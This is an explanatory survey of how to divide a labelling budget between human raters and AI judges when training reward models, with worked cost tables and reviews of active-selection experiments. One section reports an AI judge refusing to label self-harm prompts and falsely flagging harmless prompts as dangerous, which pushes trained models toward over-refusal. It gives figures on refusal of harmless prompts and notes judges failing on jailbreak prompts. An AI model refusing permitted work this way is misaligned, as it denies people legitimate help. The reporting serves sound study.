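|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 0.09 | $1 | 100% | 100% |
| Coding | 0.16 | $4 | 11% | 67% |
| Medical and legal advice | 0.16 | $16 | 6% | 61% |
| Dangerous requests | 0.25 | $4 | 7.5% | 46% |

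The judge is useless for everyday conversation because the reward model gets only 10% of those comparisons wrong. Assuming a 10% chance of error on every comparison would give the same squared error as using the judge, and would cost nothing. An AI judge therefore has to become more accurate as the reward model improves to remain worth buying.

Accuracy matters much more than price here. Even a free judge could reduce the variance for dangerous requests only to 36% of the human-only figure, a ratio of m/V. At the same price as before, a judge that gave yes-or-no answers and disagreed with humans 20% of the time would have a squared error of 0.20, and the variance would be 88% of the human-only figure. Reporting those answers as probabilities of 80% and 20% would lower the squared error to 0.16 and the variance to 74%. A developer should therefore adjust the judge's probabilities to match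 how often it is right, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did in their experiments.

### Sending the harder items to humans

The formula gives every comparison the same chance of a human rating. If the AI judge is more reliable on some comparisons than on others, the developer can do better by asking humans more often where the judge is likely to be wrong. Let u be the judge's expected squared error on a comparison. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the optimal probability of asking for a human rating is proportional to √u, up to a threshold above which a human should always rate.

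Suppose u is 0.01 for half of the dangerous requests and 0.17 for the other half, so the average is still 0.09. Under the active rule, humans should rate 2.5% of the easy half and 10.3% of the hard half. The variance falls to 35% of the human-only figure, compared with 46% at a fixed rate. If u is the same for every request, the active rule is the same as the fixed rate.

Nobody knows u in advance, so the experiments estimated it as G(1 − G), where G is the weak rater's own probability. This estimate is correct only if the weak rater's probabilities are correct.

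One test used comparisons from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the active rule needed about 40% of the budget that the strong rater alone needed. However, both raters were AI models. The strong rating was the majority of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the weak rater was a smaller model that the researchers had trained to predict those judgments. The researchers took the rule's settings from comparisons between other models, so they did not have to pay to find them.

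A developer without such related data doesn't know V, m or u at the start. In that case, the researchers had the strong rater label the first 200 items and estimated the settings from those labels. The rules still beat the strong rater alone, but by less. For small tests, the cost of these initial labels can exceed any saving. A yes-or-no rating has a variance of at most 0.25, so a standard error of 5 percentage points needs at most 0.25/0.05² = 100 strong ratings, fewer than the 200 used to estimate the settings.

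Two of the datasets had human ratings. On AttributedQA, combining the raters helped, but the active rule was only slightly better than the fixed rate. On Seahorse, a collection of summaries, the weak rater was poor, and even ideal settings gave small gains. The active rule would often have done much better with the true errors instead of the judge's own estimates, so poor estimates of uncertainty limited its performance. An overconfident judge is especially harmful because if humans rate only 2.5% of the items it considers easy, each mistake they find there is multiplied by 40.

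The fixed rate needs only two averages, V and m, and is the safer choice for a developer who has not checked the judge's confidence against human ratings.

### Training on cheap labels

A reward model trained on AI labels learns the judge's biases along with its correct labels. AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves and whichever answer comes first. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that mixing a few human comparisons into many AI-labelled ones generally does not correct such biases. For example, 500 human labels added to 50,000 AI labels make up only about 1% of the data, so they have little influence.

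The correction for averages can be built into training, but the developer has to do it deliberately. Xia and colleagues changed the loss that training minimises:

corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled data − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels)

The part in brackets uses only comparisons labelled by both humans and the AI judge. It is zero where the two agree, and where they disagree it pushes training away from the AI's choice and towards the human's. A further weight adjusts for responses that came from a different language model. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the method performed almost as well as training on human labels alone. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction for image generators matched or exceeded training on human labels alone.

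The correction can remove only the biases that appear in the human-labelled comparisons. If humans label no comparisons involving dangerous requests, the AI judge's errors on those requests remain in the loss.

### A few good labels or many poor ones?

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), an early experiment, varied the mix of correct labels, priced at $1 each, and weak labels, priced at $0.10. The weak labels came from a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Mallen and Belrose trained Llama-3 8B first on weak labels and then on correct ones, and tested it on questions with two possible answers. The table shows the best mix they found at each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

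| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With a very small budget, the model had not yet learned what the task was, and it learned more from ten weak labels than from a single correct one. With a medium budget, the model learned the task from weak labels until they stopped helping, then improved further with correct labels. When the budget was large enough for about a thousand correct labels, weak labels were hardly worth buying.

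Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On the academic test MMLU, neither 256 nor 1,024 correct labels reliably brought out what Llama-3 8B knew, but the same numbers brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, though it differed from the Llama models in more than size. Today's much stronger models may therefore benefit from cheap labels only at very small budgets, at least on tasks they already understand. The dollar thresholds do not carry over to preferences, because the questions tested had correct answers that the model partly knew before training.

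In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to their starting data barely improved their reward models. But 290,000 comparisons, 1.8% of their curated set, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Careful filtering, most of it automatic, can therefore replace some human labels.

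### True answers or preferences?

Sometimes the developer can choose between two kinds of human judgment. For example, a physician could work out the correct urgency of a medical case (a true label) or just say which of two AI estimates is closer (a preference). *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between the two, using a method called preference-calibrated active learning (PCAL).

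Two AI models first give free estimates for every item. A preference costs 1 unit, and a true label costs ρ units and also reveals which estimate was closer. PCAL then works in three steps:

1. From an initial set of items with true labels, estimate how the final variance depends on what the developer buys for each item.
2. Find the probabilities of buying a true label, a preference or nothing that minimise this variance within the budget.
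3. Buy judgments at random with those probabilities, and combine all the data with a correction similar to that of Angelopoulos and colleagues.

Dong and colleagues prove that preferences cannot fully replace true labels. If true labels contain any information that the preferences lack, the variance grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero. For example, a developer who knows only that 7 is closer to the true value than 3 can't tell whether that value is 6 or 60.

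They also give a condition for buying preferences when the probabilities are the same for every item. Preferences belong in the best plan if

ρ > (information gained from a true label) / (information gained from a preference)

where both gains are relative to having only the AI estimates. If a true label is five times as informative, preferences are worth buying when a true label costs more than five times as much.

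The researchers tested PCAL on 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness, and measured how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model provided the free estimates. PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, and they were still about as reliable as they should be. The test favoured PCAL in two ways. The researchers calculated the preferences from the human scores, so the preferences contained no mistakes, and the first step used 1,000 fully labelled requests that did not count towards the budget.

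PCAL estimates a quantity and does not train a reward model, so developers cannot use its formula to set a training budget. It also works only where a true answer exists. A developer could use it to measure errors in medical advice, where experts can establish the right answer, but could hardly use it to assess the tone of a condolence letter.

### Routing comparisons to humans or AI

For training on preferences, the closest evidence comes from Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, who studied which comparisons to send to humans when an AI model labels the rest. Their method first has the model that will be trained predict each person's choice as a probability, q. Three larger models make their own predictions, whose average is μ. The estimated error of the AI label is then

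μ(1 − q)² + (1 − μ)q²

and comparisons with a large value go to humans. If q is 0.9 and the larger models also say 0.9, the value is 0.09. If all of them say 0.5, it is 0.25. If q is 0.9 but the larger models say 0.3, it is 0.57. The rule therefore detects confident mistakes, which a rule based only on the model's own uncertainty would miss. It can also give extra weight to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the AI predicts badly.

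The researchers obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons and trained a model on the whole set with direct preference optimization. They measured how well it predicted people's choices, and compared it with models trained on only AI labels and on only true labels. Their method closed 75% to 86% of the gap between the AI-label and true-label models, while selecting comparisons by the model's own uncertainty closed 40% to 49%.

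These percentages make the benefit look larger than it was. The method beat its strongest competitor by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of predictive score, so the whole gap was probably only a point or two. The "human" labels were also synthetic preferences of invented people. In a small test with 13 real raters, the method's responses ranked about as well on average as those of the model trained only on true labels, although that model's responses came first more often (38% of rankings compared with 27%).

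Giving some people priority over others affected the labels much more than the trained model. Without the extra weight for badly predicted people, doubling the weight of a group that made up 10% of the people gave it over a third of the human labels and improved the quality of its labels by 9 to 10 points. After training, however, each measure of predictive score differed by at most 0.13 points across the four settings tested. Ding and colleagues also tried a correction like the one for averages, which hardly changed the average score but helped the people whose preferences the model predicted worst.

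### Where AI judges fail

The main objection to replacing human judges with AI ones is that AI judges can fail on the prompts where mistakes are most dangerous. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, examined a labelling system in which Llama-3.3-70B classifies prompts and responses, for example by topic and by whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions. Fixed rules then turn these classifications into preference labels.

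The model produced a valid classification for 192 of 200 prompts that people had also annotated. All eight failures were among the 22 prompts marked as both harmful and about self-harm. In these eight cases, the model refused or wrote a message encouraging the user to seek help. The failure rate was 36% in that group, compared with 4% overall. If the failures had been spread at random, the chance of all eight landing in that group would be less than one in 100 million. The test covered only one model with one set of instructions, so other judges may fail less often or on different prompts.

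Valid classifications can also be wrong, which is harder to notice than a missing label, and the errors can favour refusals. The model wrongly marked 43 prompts as asking for step-by-step instructions and never made the opposite mistake. Under the rules, if a prompt asks for such instructions on a sensitive topic, a refusal is justified and a substantive answer is harmful, so these errors can teach a model to refuse harmless questions.

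How a developer uses the judge also matters. Lyu and Rahmani also asked the same model for direct verdicts on 443 pairs of responses, and these reversed 93 of the rule-based labels. A model trained on the direct verdicts refused 45.6% of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 40.5% for one trained on the rule-based labels. Both models refused about 85% of toxic prompts. The rule-based system had selected the pairs, so the experiment does not show which kind of labelling is better in general.

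Deliberate attacks make judging harder still. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), whom Lyu and Rahmani cite, found that AI judges of harmfulness can perform close to chance on prompts designed to break a model's safeguards. A judge at chance level has a squared error of at least 0.25, which is too high to meet the condition of Angelopoulos and colleagues for dangerous requests. The 46% in the worked example depended on a squared error of 0.09 in the dangerous-request stratum, where that assumption is least safe.

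A judge's average error would not reveal that it does much worse on a rare type of prompt. If its squared error were 0.09 on most prompts but 0.5 on dangerous requests, which make up 0.5% of the total, the average would be 0.092. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge's accuracy is uneven, and proposes a version of its method that allows the judge's error rates to vary between groups.

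The developer should therefore measure the judge separately in each stratum before relying on it, and send every invalid output to a human instead of discarding it. For dangerous requests, 100 human ratings would cost $400 and would measure how often the judge disagrees with humans to within about ten percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a judge that is wrong 10% of the time from one that is guessing.

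## Does asking about the most uncertain comparisons beat asking at random?

Uncertainty-driven selection is meant to avoid paying for comparisons whose outcome the reward model can already predict. The developer computes how uncertain the current model is about each candidate comparison and sends raters the most uncertain ones. Random selection needs no such computation. Experiments published in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about which method works better.

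### Uncertainty that labels can remove, and disagreement that they cannot

A reward model can predict a 50% chance that a rater will prefer one response to another for two different reasons. One is that people disagree. If half of all people prefer a warm condolence letter and half prefer a restrained one, 50% is the right prediction and will stay right after a thousand more labels. The other is that the model has been trained on too few similar comparisons. When two answers recommend different doses of a medicine, nearly every physician may pick the same answer, but a model trained on few medical comparisons can't predict which. Some well-chosen labels could then move its prediction close to 0% or 100%. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second, which more data can remove, epistemic.

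A single prediction cannot separate the two, so developers often train an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random weights. Where the data settle a question, the members agree. Where data are scarce, their predictions differ. Let p be one member's probability that the rater picks response A, and p̄ the average over all members. The variance of the rater's choice then splits into two parts:

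p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across the ensemble

The first part estimates the disagreement that would remain however many labels the developer bought, and the second estimates the uncertainty that more labels could remove. If every member predicts 50% for the letters, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.25 and 0. If half the members predict 10% for the doses and half predict 90%, the same total splits into 0.09 and 0.16.

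### The main scores

Predictive entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is for whatever reason:

H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)

The first common score is the entropy H(p), which is 1 bit at 50%, falls to 0 at certainty, and needs only one model. The second is the variance of p across the ensemble, the removable part of the split above. The third is expected information gain, H(p̄) minus the average of H(p), which measures how much the rater's answer would reduce uncertainty, on average, about which ensemble member is right.

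| Ensemble's predictions | Entropy | Variance across ensemble | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% (letters) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 10%, half 90% (doses) | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Half 60%, half 90% | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| All 95% | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy gives the letters and the doses the same priority, so using it, like using Neyman's rule in training, spends money on disagreement that labels cannot remove. The other two scores are zero for the letters, but they are also zero when all the ensemble's members have learned the same mistake, because the members then agree.

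Expected information gain is closely related to D-optimal design, which uses Fisher information. Shen and colleagues point out that the two coincide when the uncertainty about the weights follows a normal distribution. They also describe a rule that picks the pair with the largest margin, meaning the largest predicted difference in reward. This is the reverse of the entropy rule, because it selects the comparisons whose predicted outcomes are most certain.

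### Choosing prompts or choosing pairs

A developer can use these scores to choose prompts, which determines what the labels are about. The developer can also use them to choose which two responses to a prompt the rater compares. If the language model writes sixteen responses, the developer picks one of 120 possible pairs.

If every prompt still gets one label, choosing which pair of responses to compare does not change how the budget is divided between strata. Under proportional allocation of the $48,700, dangerous requests would still get 100 labels, whichever responses the raters saw. Choosing prompts by uncertainty makes the number of labels in each stratum depend on the uncertainty scores.

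### A tenfold gain with simulated raters

The strongest result in favour of uncertainty-driven selection comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. They simulated the raters with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The reward model scored both responses, and the researchers then chose between them at random, using the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model gives for those scores.

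Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, an ensemble of 100 members predicts the rater's choice for every pair, and the pair with the largest variance goes to the simulated rater.
3. The 64 choices update the reward model and the ensemble.
4. The reward model's predictions update the language model.

The members are small networks on top of one shared reward model, and together they add less than 5% to its size. Each contains a random part that training never changes, which makes the members' predictions differ until data bring them into agreement.

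One prompt asked whether the sentiment of a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning, so a rater's choice between them is informative. Ranking by entropy would probably have put the first pair near the top, because a choice between two equivalent answers is close to a coin toss.

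Asghari and colleagues compared four versions of the training:

| Version | Who writes the responses | Which pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | Two random responses |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | A random two of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | The two of 16 with the largest variance |

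With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed version matched the win rate that the offline version achieved with 200,000. The win rate is how often the simulated rater preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

This tenfold gain combines the effects of online updating and selection. The last two versions differ almost only in how they choose pairs, so the gap between their curves shows what selection adds. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves and conclude that online updating and selection each bring a large gain, but they don't quantify either. Part of the improvement also comes from adding a small positive constant to every training signal. This prevented the sharp deterioration that earlier online algorithms showed after improving for a while.

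They also project a gain of 1,000 times, with one million labels doing the work of a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation. To get it, they fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each version, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. Going from 20,000 to one million labels multiplies the information-directed version's data by 50. For the projection to hold, the offline version would have to need 5,000 times as much data for the same improvement, which implies that its b is about 2.2 times smaller. If the true ratio were 1.5, the gain at one million labels would be about 70 times. No offline run used more than 200,000 labels, so the billion lies 5,000 times beyond the data.

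The simulated rater also judged the final models, so a language model that had learned to exploit the rater's mistakes would score well. The rater's much greater size makes those mistakes harder to exploit.

### No consistent gain over random selection

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online direct preference optimization, in which the current model keeps writing new responses for comparison. The prompts came from three sets of 10,000 examples, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The rater was one of three open reward models of varying quality or one of three versions of GPT-5.

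Their selection rule has two stages. It first keeps the prompts on which the language model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the model gives each response it writes a low probability. From these prompts it takes the pairs with the largest margin, using the reward implied by the language model itself:

implied reward = τ × log(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

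Random selection used the same number of labels and training steps. The researchers ran each of 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model three times with each method. Besides the win rate against the starting model, they measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Five of the combinations show the range of outcomes:

| Data, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Test accuracy, random | Test accuracy, active |
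|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Active selection had the higher average win rate in 10 of the 27 combinations and random selection in 17, a split that chance could easily produce. But random selection did better in all six combinations with the GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 percentage points. On general instructions, active selection with these judges left the 7-billion-parameter model about as good as it was at the start, with win rates of 49% to 52%.

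Active selection seemed to help most where training was fragile. On harmlessness, under two of the judges, Gemma-2B lost an average of about 10 to 12 points of test accuracy with random selection and almost none with active selection. One collapsed model produced only empty responses by the end of training, even as its win rate with an automatic judge rose above 70%.

The evidence that active selection protects against large losses is weak. Average losses exceeded nine points in six combinations with random selection and three with active selection, but the spread of the results suggests that most of these averages reflect one collapsed run out of three. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost as much with active selection as with random.

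Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify for such a small benefit, but how much it matters depends on the price of a label. At an assumed $4 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds cost 19 cents. That is far more than the price of an AI judgment, but small next to the $1 to $16 for a human one, even if each cycle produced only one label.

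The study tested only one selection rule, which is a poor test of asking about the most uncertain comparisons. The rule's second stage picks the pairs whose outcome the model predicts most confidently, based on the margin between their implied rewards. At the start of training, the current model and the starting model are identical, so every implied reward is zero and the margin carries no information. The first stage measures the entropy of the model's responses rather than doubt about preferences. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems would do, and prompts with long answers tend to score higher because the formula adds up over all the words of a response.

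### Large quality gaps instead of uncertainty

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several selection rules under the same conditions. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote a response, and an ensemble estimated each response's reward with a margin of error. A rule then picked two of the 30, and a large language model judged them for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers used each dataset to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model directly.

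The two proposed rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, aim to pair responses that differ greatly in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference in reward that the estimates allow. If response A's reward lies between 2 and 4, B's between 0.5 and 1.5, and C's between 0 and 4, it pairs A with C, because A could be better by as much as 4. DRTS draws a random plausible reward for every response, then pairs a response whose draw is high with one whose draw is low.

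| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain, fine-tuned language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Largest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Largest against smallest Qwen model, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The gains are increases in benchmark scores that run from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for language models and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, selecting the most uncertain pairs was no better than random selection for reward models and clearly worse for fine-tuning. Both rules for finding quality gaps beat random selection in both uses.

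Melikidze and colleagues report that these rules matched or beat other methods with one-sixth of the data. This holds for fine-tuning, where 5,000 to 10,000 selected comparisons gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected comparisons, roughly a third fewer, to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

The last row of the table suggests that the gap matters more for fine-tuning than the uncertainty estimates do. The method in that row always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and assumes without asking anyone that the larger model's response is better. It produced the best fine-tuned model but by far the worst reward model. The researchers attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since the same two models wrote every pair.

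A developer can also change how the language model writes the responses, without computing any uncertainty score. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) derived such a method from the implied reward. In its theoretical version, at least half the pairs contain one response from a model pushed further in the direction training has already moved it, and one from a model pulled back towards its starting point. In the remaining pairs, both responses come from the current model.

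Suppose that, for one prompt, the starting model writes a warm answer 30% of the time and the current model 60% of the time. With τ = 1, the pushed version writes one 84% of the time and the pulled-back version 30% of the time. The rater's choice between their answers then tests whether training has moved the model the right way. Feng and colleagues prove that training on these comparisons moves the language model in nearly the direction that raises the true reward fastest. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and a reward model as the rater, the method reduced labelling and computing costs by over 40% when they collected data in rounds.

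### When uncertainty leads to the wrong questions

In theory, asking about the most uncertain comparisons can waste labels for several reasons. One is that the size of the reward difference between two responses can be very uncertain even when it is clear which response is better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* illustrates this with confidence intervals for that difference. An interval from 1 to 5 is wide, but the first response is better at every point in it. An interval from −0.5 to 1 is much narrower, but either response could be better. A rule that always picks the widest interval would request a label for the first comparison, although only the second could still be decided wrongly.

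The paper's own rule scores a comparison by

half the width of the interval − |estimated difference|

which gives 2 − 3 = −1 for the first comparison and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the second. A positive score means that the better response is still in doubt. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, each depending on a feature of its own, with a true difference of 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the widest-interval rule needs about 10,000 labels to get them all right, because it keeps returning to comparisons that are already settled. The paper's rule needs about 200.

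The simplest rule, which picks the comparisons closest to 50%, can fail in a related way. In a test with artificial data, 40 of the 100 comparisons had small differences and depended on the same combination of features. The rule picked mostly these, which gave little information about the rest, so it did far worse than every other method, including random selection.

The paper also reports results on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which records people's choices. The 50% rule fell behind at first, probably because a reward model trained on few labels cannot identify close comparisons, but it later nearly matched the best method. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved more slowly. The paper's rule, which combines elements of both, was the most accurate overall, averaged over 50 runs.

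Algorithms that update the language model as they go can fail in another way. Many are optimistic, meaning they favour responses whose reward is uncertain but might be high. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with only three possible responses. A has a reward of 1, and B and C have a reward of 0. The algorithm measures its uncertainty relative to A. The first comparison is between two randomly drawn responses, and with probability 4/9 neither is A. The data then don't rule out that B and C are far better than A, so the optimistic algorithm almost stops producing A and has raters compare B with C. Those comparisons provide no information about A, so the uncertainty relative to A never shrinks.

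Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, the language model stays far from the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by τ. If that ratio is 10, this takes about 11,000 rounds. Comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference model does not solve the problem if that model is poor, because the new response nearly always wins and the label carries little information. Li and Yan propose comparing the current model's response with one from the previous version, which also improves over training. Their guarantee covers a fixed list of responses without prompts, which is much simpler than a language model.

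Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a few early comparisons happen to go against a kind of response, the language model soon stops writing it. A measure of uncertainty averaged over the model's current responses then barely reflects the lack of data on that kind. They instead compute a bonus from the record of past comparisons. In the simplest case, with a single feature, the bonus is proportional to 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of past comparisons that involved the feature, so it falls to half its starting value after 3 comparisons and a tenth after 99. A kind of response that raters have seldom judged therefore keeps a large bonus until they have judged it more often.

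### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Rater | What the rule selected | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model | Pairs | Variance across ensemble | Better than random |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models, GPT-5 | Prompts, then pairs | Response entropy, then margin | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | AI judge | Pairs | Largest uncertainty | Level for reward models, worse for fine-tuning |
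| Melikidze and colleagues | AI judge | Pairs | Quality gap | Better than random |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward models | Pairs from 500 prompts | D-optimal | Best of eight rules |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | People | Comparisons, one pair per prompt | Interval width minus estimated difference | Better than random |

Part of the conflict comes from the baseline. The tenfold gain at Google DeepMind is relative to offline training, in which the starting model writes every response. Random selection in the study by Oh and colleagues was already online, using fresh responses from the current model. The comparable baseline at Google DeepMind is online training with random pairs. Choosing uncertain pairs beat that baseline too, so the results still disagree, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

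Both studies used simulated labels, so the labels cannot explain the difference, but they do limit what can be concluded about people. A selection rule can waste labels on questions that divide people by their values. This weakness would show up with real raters, but not with an artificial rater that has a single reward function and therefore no conflicting tastes. The PRISM experiment on dual active learning already gives reason for caution, since choosing only the comparisons gave a lower human score than choosing at random.

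The scoring rule probably explains more. The successful rule looked for pairs on which an ensemble disagreed, while the unsuccessful one, from Oh and colleagues, ended up choosing pairs with a large predicted gap. But the scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation, because Melikidze and colleagues also selected pairs by an ensemble's uncertainty and found no benefit. Their best rules favoured large predicted gaps, as Oh and colleagues' rule did. However, their gaps were between 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues compared responses from one model, using rewards implied by that same model.

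How the labels are used also seems to matter. Asghari and colleagues trained a reward model on the labels and used it to score further responses. They report that their attempts without a reward model were not competitive. Oh and colleagues trained the language model directly on the chosen pairs. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, selection by uncertainty did worst with this kind of direct training. A pair of equally good answers may be informative about the reward but a weak example of what to write and what to avoid.

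No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation is tentative. The evidence supports collecting comparisons on the current model's responses before working on any selection rule. Choosing pairs by ensemble variance or D-optimal design may then help further, but entropy alone is a poor choice. A developer can check whether selection helps by training a second reward model on an equal number of randomly chosen pairs.

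### The division across tasks remains untested

None of these experiments compared ways of dividing labels between coding, medicine and other tasks. Asghari and colleagues collected one label for each prompt, in random order, so the mix of subjects did not change. They list prompt selection as future work, as do Melikidze and colleagues. Oh and colleagues did select prompts, but they had no control over the topics in their data and did not test prompt selection separately from pair selection.

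The experiments also did not account for prices. In the running example, a $16 medical comparison would have to be more than 16 times as informative as a $1 conversation to be the better purchase, and nobody has shown that these scores are accurate enough across subjects to make that calculation. The developer can still combine the methods by fixing the number of labels for each stratum, then using a selection rule only to choose the pairs within it.

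## How many judgments should rare but dangerous behaviours get?

The number depends on what the developer wants to minimise. Cost-optimal allocation gives dangerous requests only 125 labels, about 1% of the money, because they are too rare to affect the precision of the overall error rate much.

Changing what is being estimated can change which group should get more measurements. Harding and colleagues show that estimating each group's average is equivalent to estimating the population's average with all groups treated as equal shares of the population. In their clinic example, 152 urban and 424 rural measurements were best for estimating the state's average. By the same formula, a planner who wants separate averages for active and inactive people, and cares equally about both, should take about 600 urban and 200 rural measurements.

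### Worst-group allocation

A developer who wants no stratum to remain poorly measured can minimise the largest of the four variances, Sₕ²/nₕ, while spending exactly B. At the best allocation, all four are equal. If one stratum were less certain than the rest, the developer could move money to it from the others and lower the maximum. Let v be the common variance. Then nₕ = Sₕ²/v, and the budget equation gives v = Σₖ cₖSₖ² / B, so

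nₕ = B × Sₕ² / Σₖ cₖSₖ²

The share of prompts, Wₕ, no longer affects the allocation. In the running example, the values of cₕSₕ² are 0.09, 0.64, 2.56 and 1.00, which add up to 4.29. Dangerous requests therefore get 48,700 × 0.25/4.29, or about 2,840 labels, and every stratum has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

Getting this precision raises the standard error of the overall rate from 0.22 to 0.70 points, and the developer would need about ten times the budget to bring it back down. Medical and legal advice, rather than dangerous requests, also takes 60% of the budget, because a stratum no longer gets a smaller share of the labels when its labels are expensive.

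Worst-group allocation ignores each group's share of requests, so it still works if those shares change. The share of dangerous requests may not stay at its natural 0.5%, because attackers can send as many as they like. Whatever the mix becomes, the standard error of the overall rate cannot exceed 0.9 points.

The main weakness is that the result depends on how finely the developer divides the prompts. Suppose the developer splits dangerous requests into ten kinds with the same standard deviation and price. The ten kinds together would get about 9,160 labels and 75% of the money, up from 23%, even though the requests haven't changed.

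Minimising the sum of the four variances is less extreme than minimising the largest. Harding and colleagues use this objective for group averages, and with known standard deviations it gives nₕ ∝ Sₕ/√cₕ. The overall standard error is then 0.39 points, and the largest standard error for any stratum is 1.1 points, for medical and legal advice.

### Harm-weighted allocation

The developer can also keep the overall error rate as the target but count some errors more than others. Let gₕ be the harm weight of stratum h, meaning how many ordinary errors one error there is worth. The quantity to estimate is

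harm-weighted error = Σₕ gₕWₕ × (error rate in stratum h)

and its variance is Σₕ (gₕWₕ)²Sₕ²/nₕ. This is the variance from the cost-optimal derivation with gₕWₕ in place of Wₕ, so the same steps lead to

nₕ = B × (gₕWₕSₕ/√cₕ) / Σₖ gₖWₖSₖ√cₖ

If an error on a dangerous request has weight 100 and every other error has weight 1, the terms gₕWₕSₕ√cₕ are 0.21, 0.20, 0.072 and 0.5. The last term is for dangerous requests and makes up 51% of the total, so they get 51% of the money although they are 0.5% of prompts.

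| | Cost-optimal | Worst-group | Harm-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 21,000 | 1,020 | 10,410 |
| Coding | 5,000 | 1,820 | 2,480 |
| Medical and legal advice | 450 | 1,820 | 220 |
| Dangerous requests | 125 | 2,840 | 6,200 |
| Standard error, overall error rate | 0.22 points | 0.70 points | 0.31 points |
| Standard error, medical and legal advice | 1.9 points | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |
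| Standard error, dangerous requests | 4.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |

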